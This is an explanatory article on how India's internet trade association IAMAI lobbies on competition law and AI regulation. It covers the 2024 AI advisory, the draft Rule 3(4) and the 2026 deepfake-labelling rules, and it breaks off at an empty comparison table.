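# The Internet and Mobile Association of India and its lobbying on AI regulation

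## What is IAMAI, and whom does it speak for?

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) is the main trade association of India's internet companies. It was founded in 2004 and by its own count had more than 800 members in mid-2026. They range from Google, Meta and Amazon to Indian payment firms, publishers, online shops and start-ups. When a ministry or regulator proposes new rules, IAMAI writes to it on its members' behalf. Since 2024, those rules have included several on artificial intelligence.

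Companies this different often want different things from the government. In 2023 a group of Indian founders, including two former chairmen of IAMAI, publicly accused the association of speaking for the large American companies. The dispute was about competition law, but IAMAI also writes the submissions on AI, so it helps to know how it reaches a position and who can object.

### Members, votes and money

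IAMAI is a not-for-profit society registered under the Societies Registration Act of 1860, according to its website. Its members elect a 24-seat governing council every two years, with one vote per member, according to IAMAI's *Our Leadership*. The council sets the strategy, and three elected office-bearers and the association's president, Subho Ray, carry it out.

As of November 2026, the chairman is M N Srinivasu, co-founder of the payment processor BillDesk. Harshil Mathur of Razorpay is vice-chairman and Sameer Nigam of PhonePe is treasurer. All three run payment companies. Firms in payments, cards or lending, including Visa, Mastercard and Amazon Pay, hold 14 of the 24 seats. Google and Meta have no seat, and neither does any company whose main business is building AI models.

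Large foreign companies have few seats on the council, but they are better placed in IAMAI's committees, which also influence what it tells the government. IAMAI has more than 17 committees, and its Public Policy Committee steers its dealings with the government on data governance, safe harbour and online safety. The members elected Saurabh Singh, head of digital and AI policy for India and South Asia at Amazon Web Services (AWS), to chair that committee, according to Mondal's *IAMAI names AWS’s Saurabh Singh as Chair of Public Policy Committee*. Singh's co-chairs come from the ride-hailing company Rapido and the caller-identification service Truecaller, and the previous chair came from Spotify. A Google director became co-chair of the digital advertising committee in July 2025, according to exchange4media's *Shantanu Sirohi, CEO, Interactive Avenues elected as IAMAI committee chair* (2025).

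IAMAI's membership has grown quickly. It reported 510 members in 2022–23 and "over 600" in an October 2024 submission to the telecom regulator. Its website listed 620+ in July 2025 and 800+ a year later. The site shows only about twenty names at a time and changes them, so a company missing from one list may still be a member. At different times it has shown Meta, Spotify, the matchmaking site Shaadi.com, Amazon Web Services, Airbnb, ShareChat and Paytm. Inc42, an Indian news site that covers start-ups, also named Apple, Google, Ola and PhonePe as members in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon all train large AI models. E2E Networks, an Indian member, rents out computing power that others use to train theirs.

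IAMAI is less open about its money. It charges a membership fee, which it lowered in 2006–07 to let start-ups in, and it runs conferences and awards that members attend free or enter at a discount. Its membership page doesn't list a fee scale or show how much each company pays. In 2023, a start-up co-founder alleged that Big Tech was "bankrolling" the association, a claim that its public pages neither support nor rule out. Each member has one vote, which limits the influence a large subscription can buy in an election, but a company with a big policy team could still do most of the committee work.

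### Safe harbour, and how the ministry consults

Much of what IAMAI asks for concerns a legal protection called *safe harbour*. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 spares an *intermediary* liability for what its users post. An intermediary is a service that stores or carries other people's content, such as a social network, a web host or a search engine. To qualify, it must perform the due diligence listed in the IT Rules of 2021, among other conditions. In the same 2024 submission, which was about spam calls, IAMAI described the basic case as one where the intermediary doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. A messaging service fits this description easily, but a chatbot fits it badly because it composes the text it delivers.

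IAMAI says the government invited it in 2008–09 to draft the rules under Section 79. It later challenged the section in the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2015 on a batch of petitions that included IAMAI's. The court held that platforms have to remove content only after a court order or a government notice.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes most of the rules on platforms and AI. It normally posts a draft on its website, sets a deadline for written comments and meets companies and their associations. It can then issue the final rules without a prior vote in Parliament. For a wholly new policy, it may publish a consultation paper before drafting rules. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised one on AI regulation within a month.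 Unlike the telecom regulator, MeitY doesn't routinely publish the comments it receives. As a result, anyone can read IAMAI's full comments to the telecom regulator on spam calls, but some of its views on AI are known only from newspapers. India also has no general register of lobbyists, so there is no official record of who met whom or how much they spent.

### The 2023 split

Under competition law, a regulator usually penalises a company only after proving that it abused its dominance. *Ex-ante* rules put duties on large companies in advance, without requiring proof of abuse. In December 2022 the Indian parliament's finance committee recommended such rules for the largest digital platforms. In February 2023 the Ministry of Corporate Affairs set up a Committee on Digital Competition Law to decide whether India needed a new act and, if so, to draft it.

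IAMAI circulated a draft reply among its members that April. The draft, which Inc42 saw, made a fairly orthodox case against ex-ante rules. It argued that the Competition Commission of India already had "ample room" to step in under existing law. It accepted that digital markets sometimes "tip", meaning that one company ends up with nearly all the users, but argued that a regulator that acts beforehand will make mistakes because it is hard to know when a market will tip or whether the result will last. It also argued that a law that picks out companies by size may deter investment and shelter less efficient rivals.

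Some of IAMAI's own members responded furiously. On April 30 Anupam Mittal, the founder of Shaadi.com, called the association a "failing lobby for BigTech propaganda & misinformation". The next day Rohan Verma, chief executive of the digital mapping company MapmyIndia, accused it of "parroting" anti-Indian and pro-foreign views, and said it should change or lose all credence.

Murugavel Janakiraman, who runs the matchmaking company Matrimony, made a more specific complaint in Inc42's *Why Indian Startups Are Hatching No Confidence Motion Against IAMAI*. He said Indian start-ups outnumbered foreign companies among IAMAI's members, yet the association had stayed mostly silent about Google's new payment system for apps, which would hit those start-ups hard. He said it had become vocal only when a proposed law threatened Big Tech. This is the critics' best point, because it concerns which issues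 IAMAI chose to speak about and doesn't depend on who was right about ex-ante rules.

The critics could also point to IAMAI's leaders. Its chairman was Sanjay Gupta, the head of Google in India, and its vice-chairman was Shivnath Thukral, public policy director of Meta's WhatsApp in India. Executives of Google (Shailesh Rao, Rajan Anandan and Gupta) and Amazon (Amit Agarwal) held the chairmanship for ten of the fourteen years between 2009 and 2023, according to IAMAI's list of past chairmen.

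Ray answered in a letter to members that an "overwhelming majority" of them opposed a separate digital competition law. One founder, speaking anonymously, called this "an absolute eyewash" and said that most Indian start-ups wanted the law. Inc42's reports contain no tally from either side. Some members took a middle position. Alok Mittal of the lending company Indifi, for example, saw merit in the start-ups' concerns but said they were free to raise them with the government themselves.

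After two weeks of this, IAMAI filed its final submission without changing its position. According to Inc42's *IAMAI Makes Final Submission To CDCL Amid Allegations Of Big Tech Bias*, which relied on a report in the *Economic Times*, IAMAI argued that experts disagreed on which ex-ante model to follow and on whether one was necessary at all. It also argued that the government should study the effects on investment, innovation and consumers before judging whether such rules suited India.

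Harsh Jain, co-founder of the fantasy-sports company Dream Sports, succeeded Gupta as chairman in the council election later that year and served until 2025, according to CEO Insights India's *M N Srinivasu Elected as Chairman of IAMAI*. Rajesh Magow of the travel site MakeMyTrip was vice-chairman and Satyan Gajwani of Times Internet was treasurer, according to afaqs!'s *IAMAI appoints M.N. Srinivasu as Chairman*. Executives of Indian companies have held all three posts since that election. Anupam Mittal now sits on the council.

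During Gupta's 2021–23 term, the council also adopted a resolution on how to handle disagreement. IAMAI would seek the widest possible consensus and continue to represent the majority, but would give "due weightage" to contrary views from "significant minorities". In practice, a dissenting member can have a *divergent view* recorded in or beside a submission. This can be as short as the single sentence in the spam-call submission, which names the telecom operator Airtel as disagreeing but gives no reason. Reliance Jio and Culver Max have also had divergent views recorded on data protection.

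### The Digital Competition Bill

The government's committee rejected IAMAI's position. In early 2024 it published a draft Digital Competition Bill that would let the Competition Commission designate some companies as "Systemically Significant Digital Enterprises". These companies could not favour their own products over rivals' products on their platforms or tie one product to another, and the bill would limit how they use the data of businesses that sell through them. It covers nine types of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud services and advertising.

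To come under the bill automatically, a company would have to meet at least one financial threshold and one user-number threshold. The Commission could also designate a company below these levels on qualitative grounds. The table compares the draft's thresholds with the higher ones the government has since been considering. The figures come from *India’s Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a paper by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington lobby for large technology companies. One crore is ten million.

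| Test | 2024 draft | Range under study in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in India | ₹4,000 crore ($480 million) | ₹5,000 crore up to ₹30,000–50,000 crore |
| Value of goods sold through the platform in India | ₹16,000 crore ($1.92 billion) | ₹16,000 crore up to ₹75,000–100,000 crore |
| Global turnover | $30 billion | unchanged |
| Global market value | $75 billion | unchanged |
| End users in India | 10 million | 10 million up to 250–500 million |
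| Business users in India | 10,000 | unclear |

(For business users CCIA prints the same range as for end users, which can hardly be right.)

IAMAI opposed the draft and argued that it would dry up venture funding for start-ups. Four members dissented in a letter: Janakiraman's Bharat Matrimony, the dating-app company Match Group, the social network ShareChat and the streaming service Hoichoi.

A company with $480 million of turnover in India and ten million users is no longer a young start-up, so the bill would rarely apply to a business when it first looks for venture capital. The argument that the bill would hurt funding therefore depends on investors paying less today because success would bring new duties later. That could happen, but the same rules might raise the value of a start-up that competes with Google or sells through its app store, and it's unclear which effect is larger.

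Neither side has a good claim to speak for start-ups in general. The dissenters were four companies in an association of about 600, and one of them, Match Group, is American. All four do business largely through mobile apps, so they depend on Google's and Apple's app stores. Several large Indian platforms sided with IAMAI. CCIA notes that the food-delivery companies Zomato and Swiggy and the hotel company Oyo all argued that ex-ante rules would curb innovation and raise costs. These companies had grown big enough to worry about meeting the bill's thresholds themselves. A company's view of the bill seems to have depended more on whether it feared designation or the app stores than on its nationality.

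When IAMAI opposed the 2024 draft, its chairman was Jain, an Indian founder, so replacing the Google and WhatsApp executives had not changed its position. This counts against the simplest version of the 2023 charge, that IAMAI opposed ex-ante rules because Google held the chair. It is consistent with Ray's claim of a real majority, but also with a weaker version of the charge, that the companies with the most policy staff shape IAMAI's drafts whoever is chairman.

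In July 2025 the Ministry of Corporate Affairs told the lower house of Parliament that it was still examining comments on the draft Digital Competition Bill and wanted evidence from market studies before it considered ex-ante regulation (answer reproduced in TaxGuru, *Current Status of the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, 2025). This is close to what IAMAI had asked for in 2023, although IAMAI was one of many objectors. In August, *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill* (Bhandari, 2025) described the draft as "recently withdrawn", but the ministry told the upper house that month only that further studies were needed (TaxGuru, *Digital Competition Bill*, 2025).

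The bill has since come back to life. The ministry commissioned a study of the thresholds and of the effect on start-ups and small businesses, as Inc42's *MCA To Commission Study On Digital Competition Bill* reported. The Management Development Institute in Gurgaon began it in mid-2026 and expected to finish around October. According to CCIA, its questionnaires dwell on where to set the thresholds and say little about whether India needs the law at all. CCIA expected a new draft in December 2026 at the earliest, or else in February 2027, and complained that the higher thresholds would spare Indian platforms and catch mainly American ones. CCIA lobbies for companies of the kind the bill would catch, so its talk of discrimination needs some discounting. But the ranges do point that way, and if they survive, the Indian platforms that objected in 2024 will have much less reason to object again.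 (CCIA counts Flipkart among the Indian platforms, although Walmart controls it.)

The competition authorities have so far been less strict with AI. The draft bill's nine services include cloud computing but not AI models, so the bill would cover a model developer only through some other service it runs. The Competition Commission has studied AI markets separately. TaxGuru's *Enforcement of Competition Act* (2026) reproduces the government's February 2026 answer to Parliament summarising the results. The Commission found risks of concentration, lock-in, and collusion through pricing algorithms. It recommended that companies audit themselves and be more transparent, whereas the draft bill would impose duties in advance.

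### The other lobbies

Other technology lobbies also write to MeitY, and companies often belong to more than one. Nasscom, the association of India's software and IT-services industry, mainly represents exporters such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, and the Indian operations of multinationals. The Broadband India Forum, a smaller policy group in Delhi, brings together large foreign internet companies and makers of telecom and satellite equipment, and it often opposes the telecom operators. The Alliance of Digital India Foundation (ADIF) represents Indian start-ups and has campaigned against Google's app-store fees. Inc42 reported that in 2023 some of the founders who had fallen out with IAMAI considered backing ADIF, while others talked of starting a new association for Indian start-ups alone.

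## How has IAMAI responded to government control over AI models, from the March 2024 advisory to the planned AI law?

IAMAI has argued that the government should use existing laws to deal with AI's harms, and that companies should certify their own systems against voluntary standards. No public IAMAI statement has come to light on the advisory that MeitY sent to companies in March 2024, which was the government's boldest attempt to control AI models, or on the national AI guidelines of 2025 or the AI law that ministers began to discuss in 2026. IAMAI may have written to the ministry privately about any of these.

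### The March 2024 advisory

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way, and the government reacted angrily. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the advisory that followed was part of a wider effort to scrutinize foreign technology companies more closely before that spring's national election.

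On March 1, MeitY issued the advisory, which required intermediaries and platforms to get "explicit permission" from the government before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model. They also had to label such models as fallible, and the ministry proposed a pop-up asking users to acknowledge that the output might be wrong. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done, according to AI Spectrum India's *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate*.

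A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, pointed out that MeitY didn't define "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every large language model sometimes gives false answers, so a company could test a model for months and still not know whether it needed permission.

Founders, lawyers and developers objected publicly. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, posted that only large platforms would have to seek permission and that start-ups were exempt. He also called the process a kind of insurance for platforms, since users might otherwise sue them over untested models. His post helped start-ups, but its legal status was unclear, and the ministry hadn't said how to tell a start-up from a large platform.

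MeitY replaced the advisory on March 15. The description of the changes below relies on accounts by two Indian law firms, Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan and JSA (*Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, 2024).

| Duty | March 1 | March 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Get government permission for under-tested models | Yes | Dropped |
| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Yes | Dropped |
| Label such models as possibly unreliable | Yes | Kept |
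| Warn users through a pop-up | Suggested | Kept, or an equivalent |
| Stop users from sharing unlawful content through AI | Yes | Kept |
| Prevent bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Yes | Kept |
| Mark synthetic content that could mislead people | Yes | Kept |

Only the permission requirement would have let the government block a model before its release. Without it, the advisory mostly covered warnings and content, and MeitY reportedly sent the new version to just eight large platforms, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024).

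It's unclear who persuaded the ministry to drop the permission requirement. The law firm AZB & Partners wrote that the change was "presumably due to industry concerns" (AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024)), which is a plausible guess. JSA attributed it to ambiguities in the first version. Neither explanation is a reason to credit IAMAI in particular.

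IAMAI had, however, responded to an earlier advisory, in which MeitY wrote to certain intermediaries about deepfakes in December 2023 and warned that it might amend the IT Rules. IAMAI replied that the ministry should hold a consultation before making or changing any law or regulation, according to a summary in the association's newsletter. It also listed what intermediaries were already doing to comply and their existing duties to report illegal content. A few weeks later, the ministry issued the March advisory without a public consultation.

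### Whether an advisory binds anyone

MeitY could have replied that IAMAI's request didn't apply, because an advisory doesn't change the law. Most lawyers who wrote about the episode agreed that it doesn't. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, says that advisories are not binding rules in India. The commentary on Mondaq added that Indian courts had held this in many cases. It also doubted that the IT Rules allowed the ministry to issue advisories on AI, since the guidance power it found in them concerned publishers.

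Even so, ignoring the letter was risky. MeitY presented it as an explanation of duties already in the IT Rules, which companies must meet to keep safe harbour. If a court later accepted the ministry's reading, a company that had ignored the letter could lose that protection for breaking the underlying rule. This argument is reasonable for the duty to keep unlawful content off a platform but weak for the permission requirement, because the IT Rules didn't tell companies to ask the government before releasing software.

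Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher on South Asia, took a kinder view of the reversal, writing in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) that the episode showed the "nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach to AI. Two weeks is fast for a ministry to correct a mistake, but the kind of consultation IAMAI had asked for would probably have exposed the problem before any company had to worry about it.

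### Draft Rule 3(4)

Two years later, MeitY tried to settle the legal question in its own favour. On March 30, 2026, it published draft amendments to the IT Rules, including a new Rule 3(4). The rule would require intermediaries to comply with any "clarifications, advisories, orders, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice, or guidelines" that the government issued in writing about their due diligence, or risk losing their safe harbour. According to Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control*, each document would have to state its legal basis, what it covered and to whom it applied, and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

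The ministry said in its notice that the change was aimed at "strengthening intermediary compliance with clarifications, advisories and directions" and was part of its commitment to an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet (MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026)). There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because AI changes faster than a ministry can amend its rules, and companies are arguably better off with a written instruction that names its legal basis than with a letter that may or may not be binding. Had the rule been in place in March 2024, MeitY would have had to say which law let it require permission for AI models, and it might have struggled to find one.

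The safeguards are weaker than they look, though, because an instruction can be consistent with the IT Rules and still add something that isn't in them. The 2024 permission requirement, for instance, was new but arguably didn't contradict any existing rule. The conditions create a written record but don't limit the subjects the ministry can write about, as the article on Mondaq also argues.

A company that thought an instruction unlawful could challenge it in a High Court under Article 226 of the Constitution, according to JSA (2026). But unless the court suspended the instruction, the company would have to obey it during the case or risk losing its safe harbour. JSA expected companies to need a formal process for receiving the ministry's letters, checking them with lawyers and recording how they responded. Small platforms, unlike large ones, often lack the staff for this.

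In practice, the rule might give the ministry more power over the AI products of big platforms than over those of specialised AI developers. A firm that only sells access to its own chatbot may not count as an intermediary, so it may have no safe harbour to lose. Google and Meta offer AI models alongside services full of users' posts and videos, for which safe harbour matters a great deal.

Press reports in May 2026 named IAMAI and the Broadband India Forum among those who filed objections to the draft. IAMAI's grounds are less clear than those of several other groups, whose arguments are public. The rule would let the ministry create a new duty by letter, without publishing a draft first, which conflicts with IAMAI's earlier request for consultation before any change in regulation.

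The Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom set up, objected fairly mildly, asking the ministry to distinguish clearly between binding directions under the IT Act and non-binding advisories (DSCI). It warned that without this distinction, some companies would comply too little and others would remove more content than they needed to.

Civil-society and academic groups went further. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, argued that the rule exceeded the ministry's powers under the IT Act (CCG). The Act lets the government make rules but requires it to lay them before Parliament. Under Rule 3(4), an advisory would have the force of a rule without going before Parliament. Rule 3(4) itself would go before Parliament, but members would be approving a power without seeing the duties that officials later created with it. The digital-rights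 group Access Now (2026) said that changes this large should be made, if at all, by an act of Parliament, or at least through a robust legislative process. A submission hosted by JNU, a public university in Delhi, asked the ministry to withdraw the whole package.

The ministry first gave the public 15 days to comment, then added more changes on April 21 and extended the deadline to May 7. It's unclear whether the ministry has since adopted, revised or dropped Rule 3(4).

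### Existing law and voluntary standards

IAMAI set out its general position on AI rules most clearly in early 2025, when it objected to a draft technical standard. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes government standards for telecom equipment, had proposed a method for testing and rating how robust AI systems are in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. According to its newsletter, IAMAI replied that the standard might stifle India's young AI industry. It wanted the government to rely on existing laws to deal with harms from AI. It also preferred self-certification and voluntary standards to outside certification or a single framework for everyone, because companies could then adopt good practices in ways that suited them.

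Existing law covers a good deal. Fraud using a cloned voice is still a crime, and a company that misuses personal data can't blame its software. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they don't say how thoroughly a company must test a system beforehand. Self-certification could fill part of this gap, but a company that certifies its own system has an interest in passing it. This matters especially in a telecom network, where customers have little way of knowing which AI systems the operator uses but would still suffer if one failed.

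The government's policy in 2025 was close to IAMAI's position. In January, MeitY published an expert subcommittee's report with six recommendations for governing AI in India and asked for comments. According to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed*, a minister told Parliament in March that the ministry had received more than 100 comments. It is unclear whether IAMAI submitted one.

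The final guidelines came out on November 5, 2025. Their seven principles, or "sutras", include "Innovation over Restraint" (MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025)). S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025). Two days later, Nasscom praised the guidelines for relying on coordination rather than control and for managing risk with practical, evidence-based tools, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). Judging by its letter about the telecom standard, IAMAI had little reason to disagree.

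An earlier plan would have been stricter. In 2022 the government proposed replacing the IT Act with a Digital India Act, and it presented an outline in March 2023. The outline included a legal framework for testing high-risk AI systems and rules on algorithmic accountability and AI-targeted advertising, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). Compulsory testing would conflict with IAMAI's preference for self-certification, but IAMAI's view of the proposal is unknown. The government did not circulate a draft in the two years after the proposal, and PSA Legal's *Digital India Act* (2024) described the act in November 2024 as "not close to being implemented".

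The government was also funding AI development through the IndiaAI Mission, which it launched in March 2024, the same month it introduced and then dropped a requirement for permission for new models. The Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion), part of which supports Indian companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, according to Aryan (2025), in *Meity to reach out to global network of AI, machine learning experts*. IAMAI's position on the Mission is also unclear. Its members would probably want different things from it. An Indian firm that rents out computing power could gain from public spending, while Google and Meta would face subsidised competitors.

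By 2026 officials were discussing a larger budget for the IndiaAI Mission and redesigning it around sovereignty, safety, talent and research. They worried that other countries might cut off access to advanced AI, and wanted essential computing infrastructure and data to stay available to Indians regardless of events abroad (Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*).

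### The planned AI law

In July 2026, eight months after defending the decision not to regulate, Krishnan said it was time to think about a dedicated AI law because the existing IT rules might no longer be enough (Free Press Journal's *Time To Think Of Dedicated Law To Regulate AI*). He said existing laws had coped with the first problems that AI caused, but the risks were changing. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, linked the shift to cyber threats and deepfakes. The ministry no longer accepted the first half of IAMAI's argument, that existing law was sufficient. A new law might still let companies certify their own systems, which would be consistent with the second half.

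On October 8 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), it would lay the foundation for a "techno-legal" framework, a term that usually means combining legal duties with technical safeguards. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reports that its subjects would include safety, limits on harm, skills and inclusion. These subjects are too broad to show whether the government wants to bring back the requirement for permission before release. On October 23 Vaishnaw went further, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)).

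The consultation paper had still not appeared by December 6. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

MeitY has also set up a group, AIGEG, to coordinate AI policy across ministries and to sort uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the group has drawn criticism for leaving out the Reserve Bank of India, the Competition Commission and other sector regulators. The Reserve Bank already regulates many of the financial companies on IAMAI's council, so these companies could face two sets of AI rules if the bank and AIGEG don't coordinate.

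IAMAI's silence on the law so far is not very surprising, since the government has published nothing to comment on. IAMAI also asked for a consultation paper to come before any bill in its reply to the 2023 advisory. Once the paper is out, IAMAI's members may disagree about which companies should have duties under the law. Rules for companies that train large models would directly affect only a few members, while rules for every business that uses AI, say to approve loans or answer customers, would affect far more.

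## What has IAMAI said about deepfakes and the labelling of AI content?

IAMAI argues that Indian law already forbids harmful deepfakes and that it is too early to require companies to label AI content. It told MeitY so in November 2025, after the ministry proposed labels covering at least a tenth of any realistic AI-generated picture. The final rules of February 2026 dropped that figure and exempted routine editing. But they kept the duty that IAMAI's largest social media members disliked most and added a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content.

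### The 2023 advisories

In November 2023 a video with the actor Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread across Indian social media. MeitY wrote to the large platforms on November 7, reminding them to look for deepfakes and to remove them within 36 hours of a report. On December 26 it wrote again, asking intermediaries to tell users in clear language what the IT Rules forbid them to post. Neither letter required platforms to label AI content, and both relied on duties that platforms already had.

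IAMAI's reply to the December letter was fairly mild and asked for a consultation before any change in the law. At that stage, MeitY and IAMAI agreed that existing rules covered deepfakes. Serious disagreement began when MeitY decided that viewers should also be able to recognise legal AI content.

### The October 2025 draft

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on October 22, 2025. It warned in an explanatory note that convincing fakes could damage reputations, influence elections and help fraudsters.

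The draft defined *synthetically generated information* (SGI) as any information created or altered with a computer so that it reasonably appeared authentic or true. The definition covered text as well as pictures and sound, whether or not the content was harmful or made with AI.

Companies whose tools create or alter such content would have to mark it. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the mark would have to be a prominent label or permanent, unique metadata (information stored in the file about its origin), and cover at least 10% of the content. The drafting was muddled, because metadata is normally invisible and can't cover any part of a picture. MeitY presumably wanted a visible label in every case.

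A label covering ten per cent of the picture would be large. On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, a label across the full width would be 192 pixels high. A square label in one corner would take up more than two-fifths of the width.

For audio, the label had to come during the first 10% of the running time. It was unclear whether a spoken notice had to fill that period or only occur within it. If it had to fill the period, a 60-second clip would need a six-second notice, but a half-hour podcast would need one lasting three minutes.

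A new Rule 4(1A) would also require social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India to ask users whether each upload was SGI, use technical measures to check the answer, and display a label if either the user or the check identified the content as synthetic. A platform that knowingly allowed unlabelled SGI, or failed to act on it, could lose its safe harbour.

### IAMAI's objections

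The ministry extended the deadline for comments by a week at the industry's request, and IAMAI filed an 11-page submission on the last evening, November 13. Sharma (2025) reported in *Draft deepfake rules not practical* that the submission followed several consultations. IAMAI doesn't appear to have published it, but newspapers quoted from it at some length.

Its best argument was about the definition. According to Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable*, IAMAI said the definition would cover "routine, good-faith" editing in journalism, advertising, education, research and personal expression. A colour-corrected photograph, for example, would count as SGI because it looks authentic and was altered with a computer, although it misleads nobody. So would a recording with the background noise removed. Financial Express' *IAMAI flags ‘overreach’ risk in draft AI labelling rules* (2025) also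 reported a warning about "benign content".

IAMAI was right about this. Phones brighten and sharpen photographs automatically, so the draft arguably covered most of the pictures that people post. If nearly everything carried a label, viewers would soon stop noticing it, and it would no longer help them spot a deepfake. Meta had already faced a smaller version of this problem in 2024, when photographers complained that Instagram labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

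IAMAI also pointed out that satire and stylised content can be inauthentic by design without deceiving anyone. This example was weaker, because the draft covered only content that looks authentic. This excluded cartoons but included realistic parody, which can easily deceive people once someone reposts it without its context.

Groups with no commercial stake also disliked the definition. SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal group in Delhi, called it overbroad in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* because it covered every case in which a computer had played any role. IAMAI was mainly worried about uncertainty for companies and creators, while SFLC.in was worried about censorship. These concerns are connected, since a platform that can't tell what the rule covers may remove lawful posts to be safe.

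SFLC.in also argued that AI services that compose content aren't intermediaries, so MeitY couldn't regulate them unless Parliament amended the IT Act. If that is right, the labelling duty would miss some of the companies that are best placed to add labels because they control the tools that make the content.

#### Whether existing law is enough

IAMAI also argued that new rules were unnecessary because the IT Act, the IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (India's criminal code) already dealt with unlawful synthetic content. It objected in particular to a cross-cutting clause on SGI, which it said could duplicate existing duties and lead to inconsistent enforcement.

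This is largely true of the worst deepfakes. Ordinary fraud law applies, and the IT Rules already required platforms to remove artificially morphed images of a person within 24 hours of a complaint. Separate offences for fraudsters who use AI and those who use ordinary editing software would make little sense.

But the argument doesn't refute the case for labels. A fake video of a politician announcing a policy may break no law, yet thousands of people may believe it before anyone corrects it. Existing law gave these viewers no right to know that the video was synthetic. Even removing an illegal video doesn't inform people who have already seen it, while a label might have warned them.

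IT for Change's *Submission on the Draft Amendments to the Information Technology Rules, 2021* (2025) took nearly the opposite view to IAMAI's. The Bengaluru-based group said that labels and user declarations were not enough to deal with how fast synthetic content spreads. On this view, the draft did too little about the platforms' role, since their recommendation systems can show a fake to millions of people, labelled or not.

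#### Whether platforms can check

A person close to IAMAI told Sharma that the large social media companies were most concerned about the duty to verify declarations. IAMAI said in its submission that verifying declarations on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound. It also called mandatory labels "premature" because the technology was not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving".

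A platform has several ways to check whether an upload is synthetic. It can read the file's metadata, but this often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file in another format. It can look for an invisible watermark, but this works only if the company that made the AI tool added one and the platform can detect it. Otherwise it has to rely on a classifier, a program that makes an estimate from the content itself.

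Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and 5% of them are synthetic. A classifier that judges 95% of both kinds correctly would find 475,000 of the 500,000 synthetic uploads. But it would also flag 475,000 of the 9.5 million real ones, so half of the uploads it flagged would be real.

If a platform wrongly labels genuine footage of police violence as AI-generated, the police can dismiss it more easily. The policy group IGAP made similar points about detection, calling it unreliable and costly, and objected that users had no way to appeal (Fazal, 2025, *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*).

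Still, IAMAI somewhat overstated the difficulty. The draft asked for reasonable technical measures, and a platform could have met that standard by reading metadata and watermarks and using a classifier only to flag doubtful posts for review. Asking users for a declaration is even easier, and YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. The companies had better reason to fear how the government would judge them after a failure. If a fake caused a scandal, officials might well decide that the platform's measures hadn't been reasonable, and the company would have to defend its safe harbour in court.

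The privacy objection depends on what a "unique identifier" would record, which the draft didn't specify. An identifier that names only the AI tool reveals very little about the user, but one that can be traced to an account could expose an anonymous satirist or a witness who blurred faces before posting a video.

#### What IAMAI wanted instead

IAMAI called the draft "unimplementable" and predicted "large-scale disruptions" to parts of the digital economy. This criticism was fair for the definition and the 10% label, but too strong for labelling in general. China has required visible labels and metadata on AI content since September 2025, so companies can evidently operate under some labelling rules.

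IAMAI wanted MeitY to stay "technology-neutral" and focus on removing unlawful content, whatever tool had made it, rather than adopt specific measures for synthetic content. This would have spared IAMAI's members the cost of labels, but it would have given viewers no new information about the lawful content they see.

Other critics were more willing to suggest fixes to the draft. WITNESS, an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights, welcomed the government's intent in its *Submission on the Draft amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025) and proposed revised wording rule by rule. DSCI, which was founded by Nasscom, also supported the effort to curb malicious SGI and made recommendations on particular clauses.

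IAMAI's members probably cared about different parts of the draft. Only the largest social media platforms would have had to verify declarations, but the broad definition could have affected any publisher, advertiser or online shop that retouches its pictures.

### The February 2026 rules

MeitY notified the final rules on February 10, 2026, and they took effect on February 20.

| Subject | October 2025 draft | IAMAI's request | Final rules |
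|---|---|---|---|
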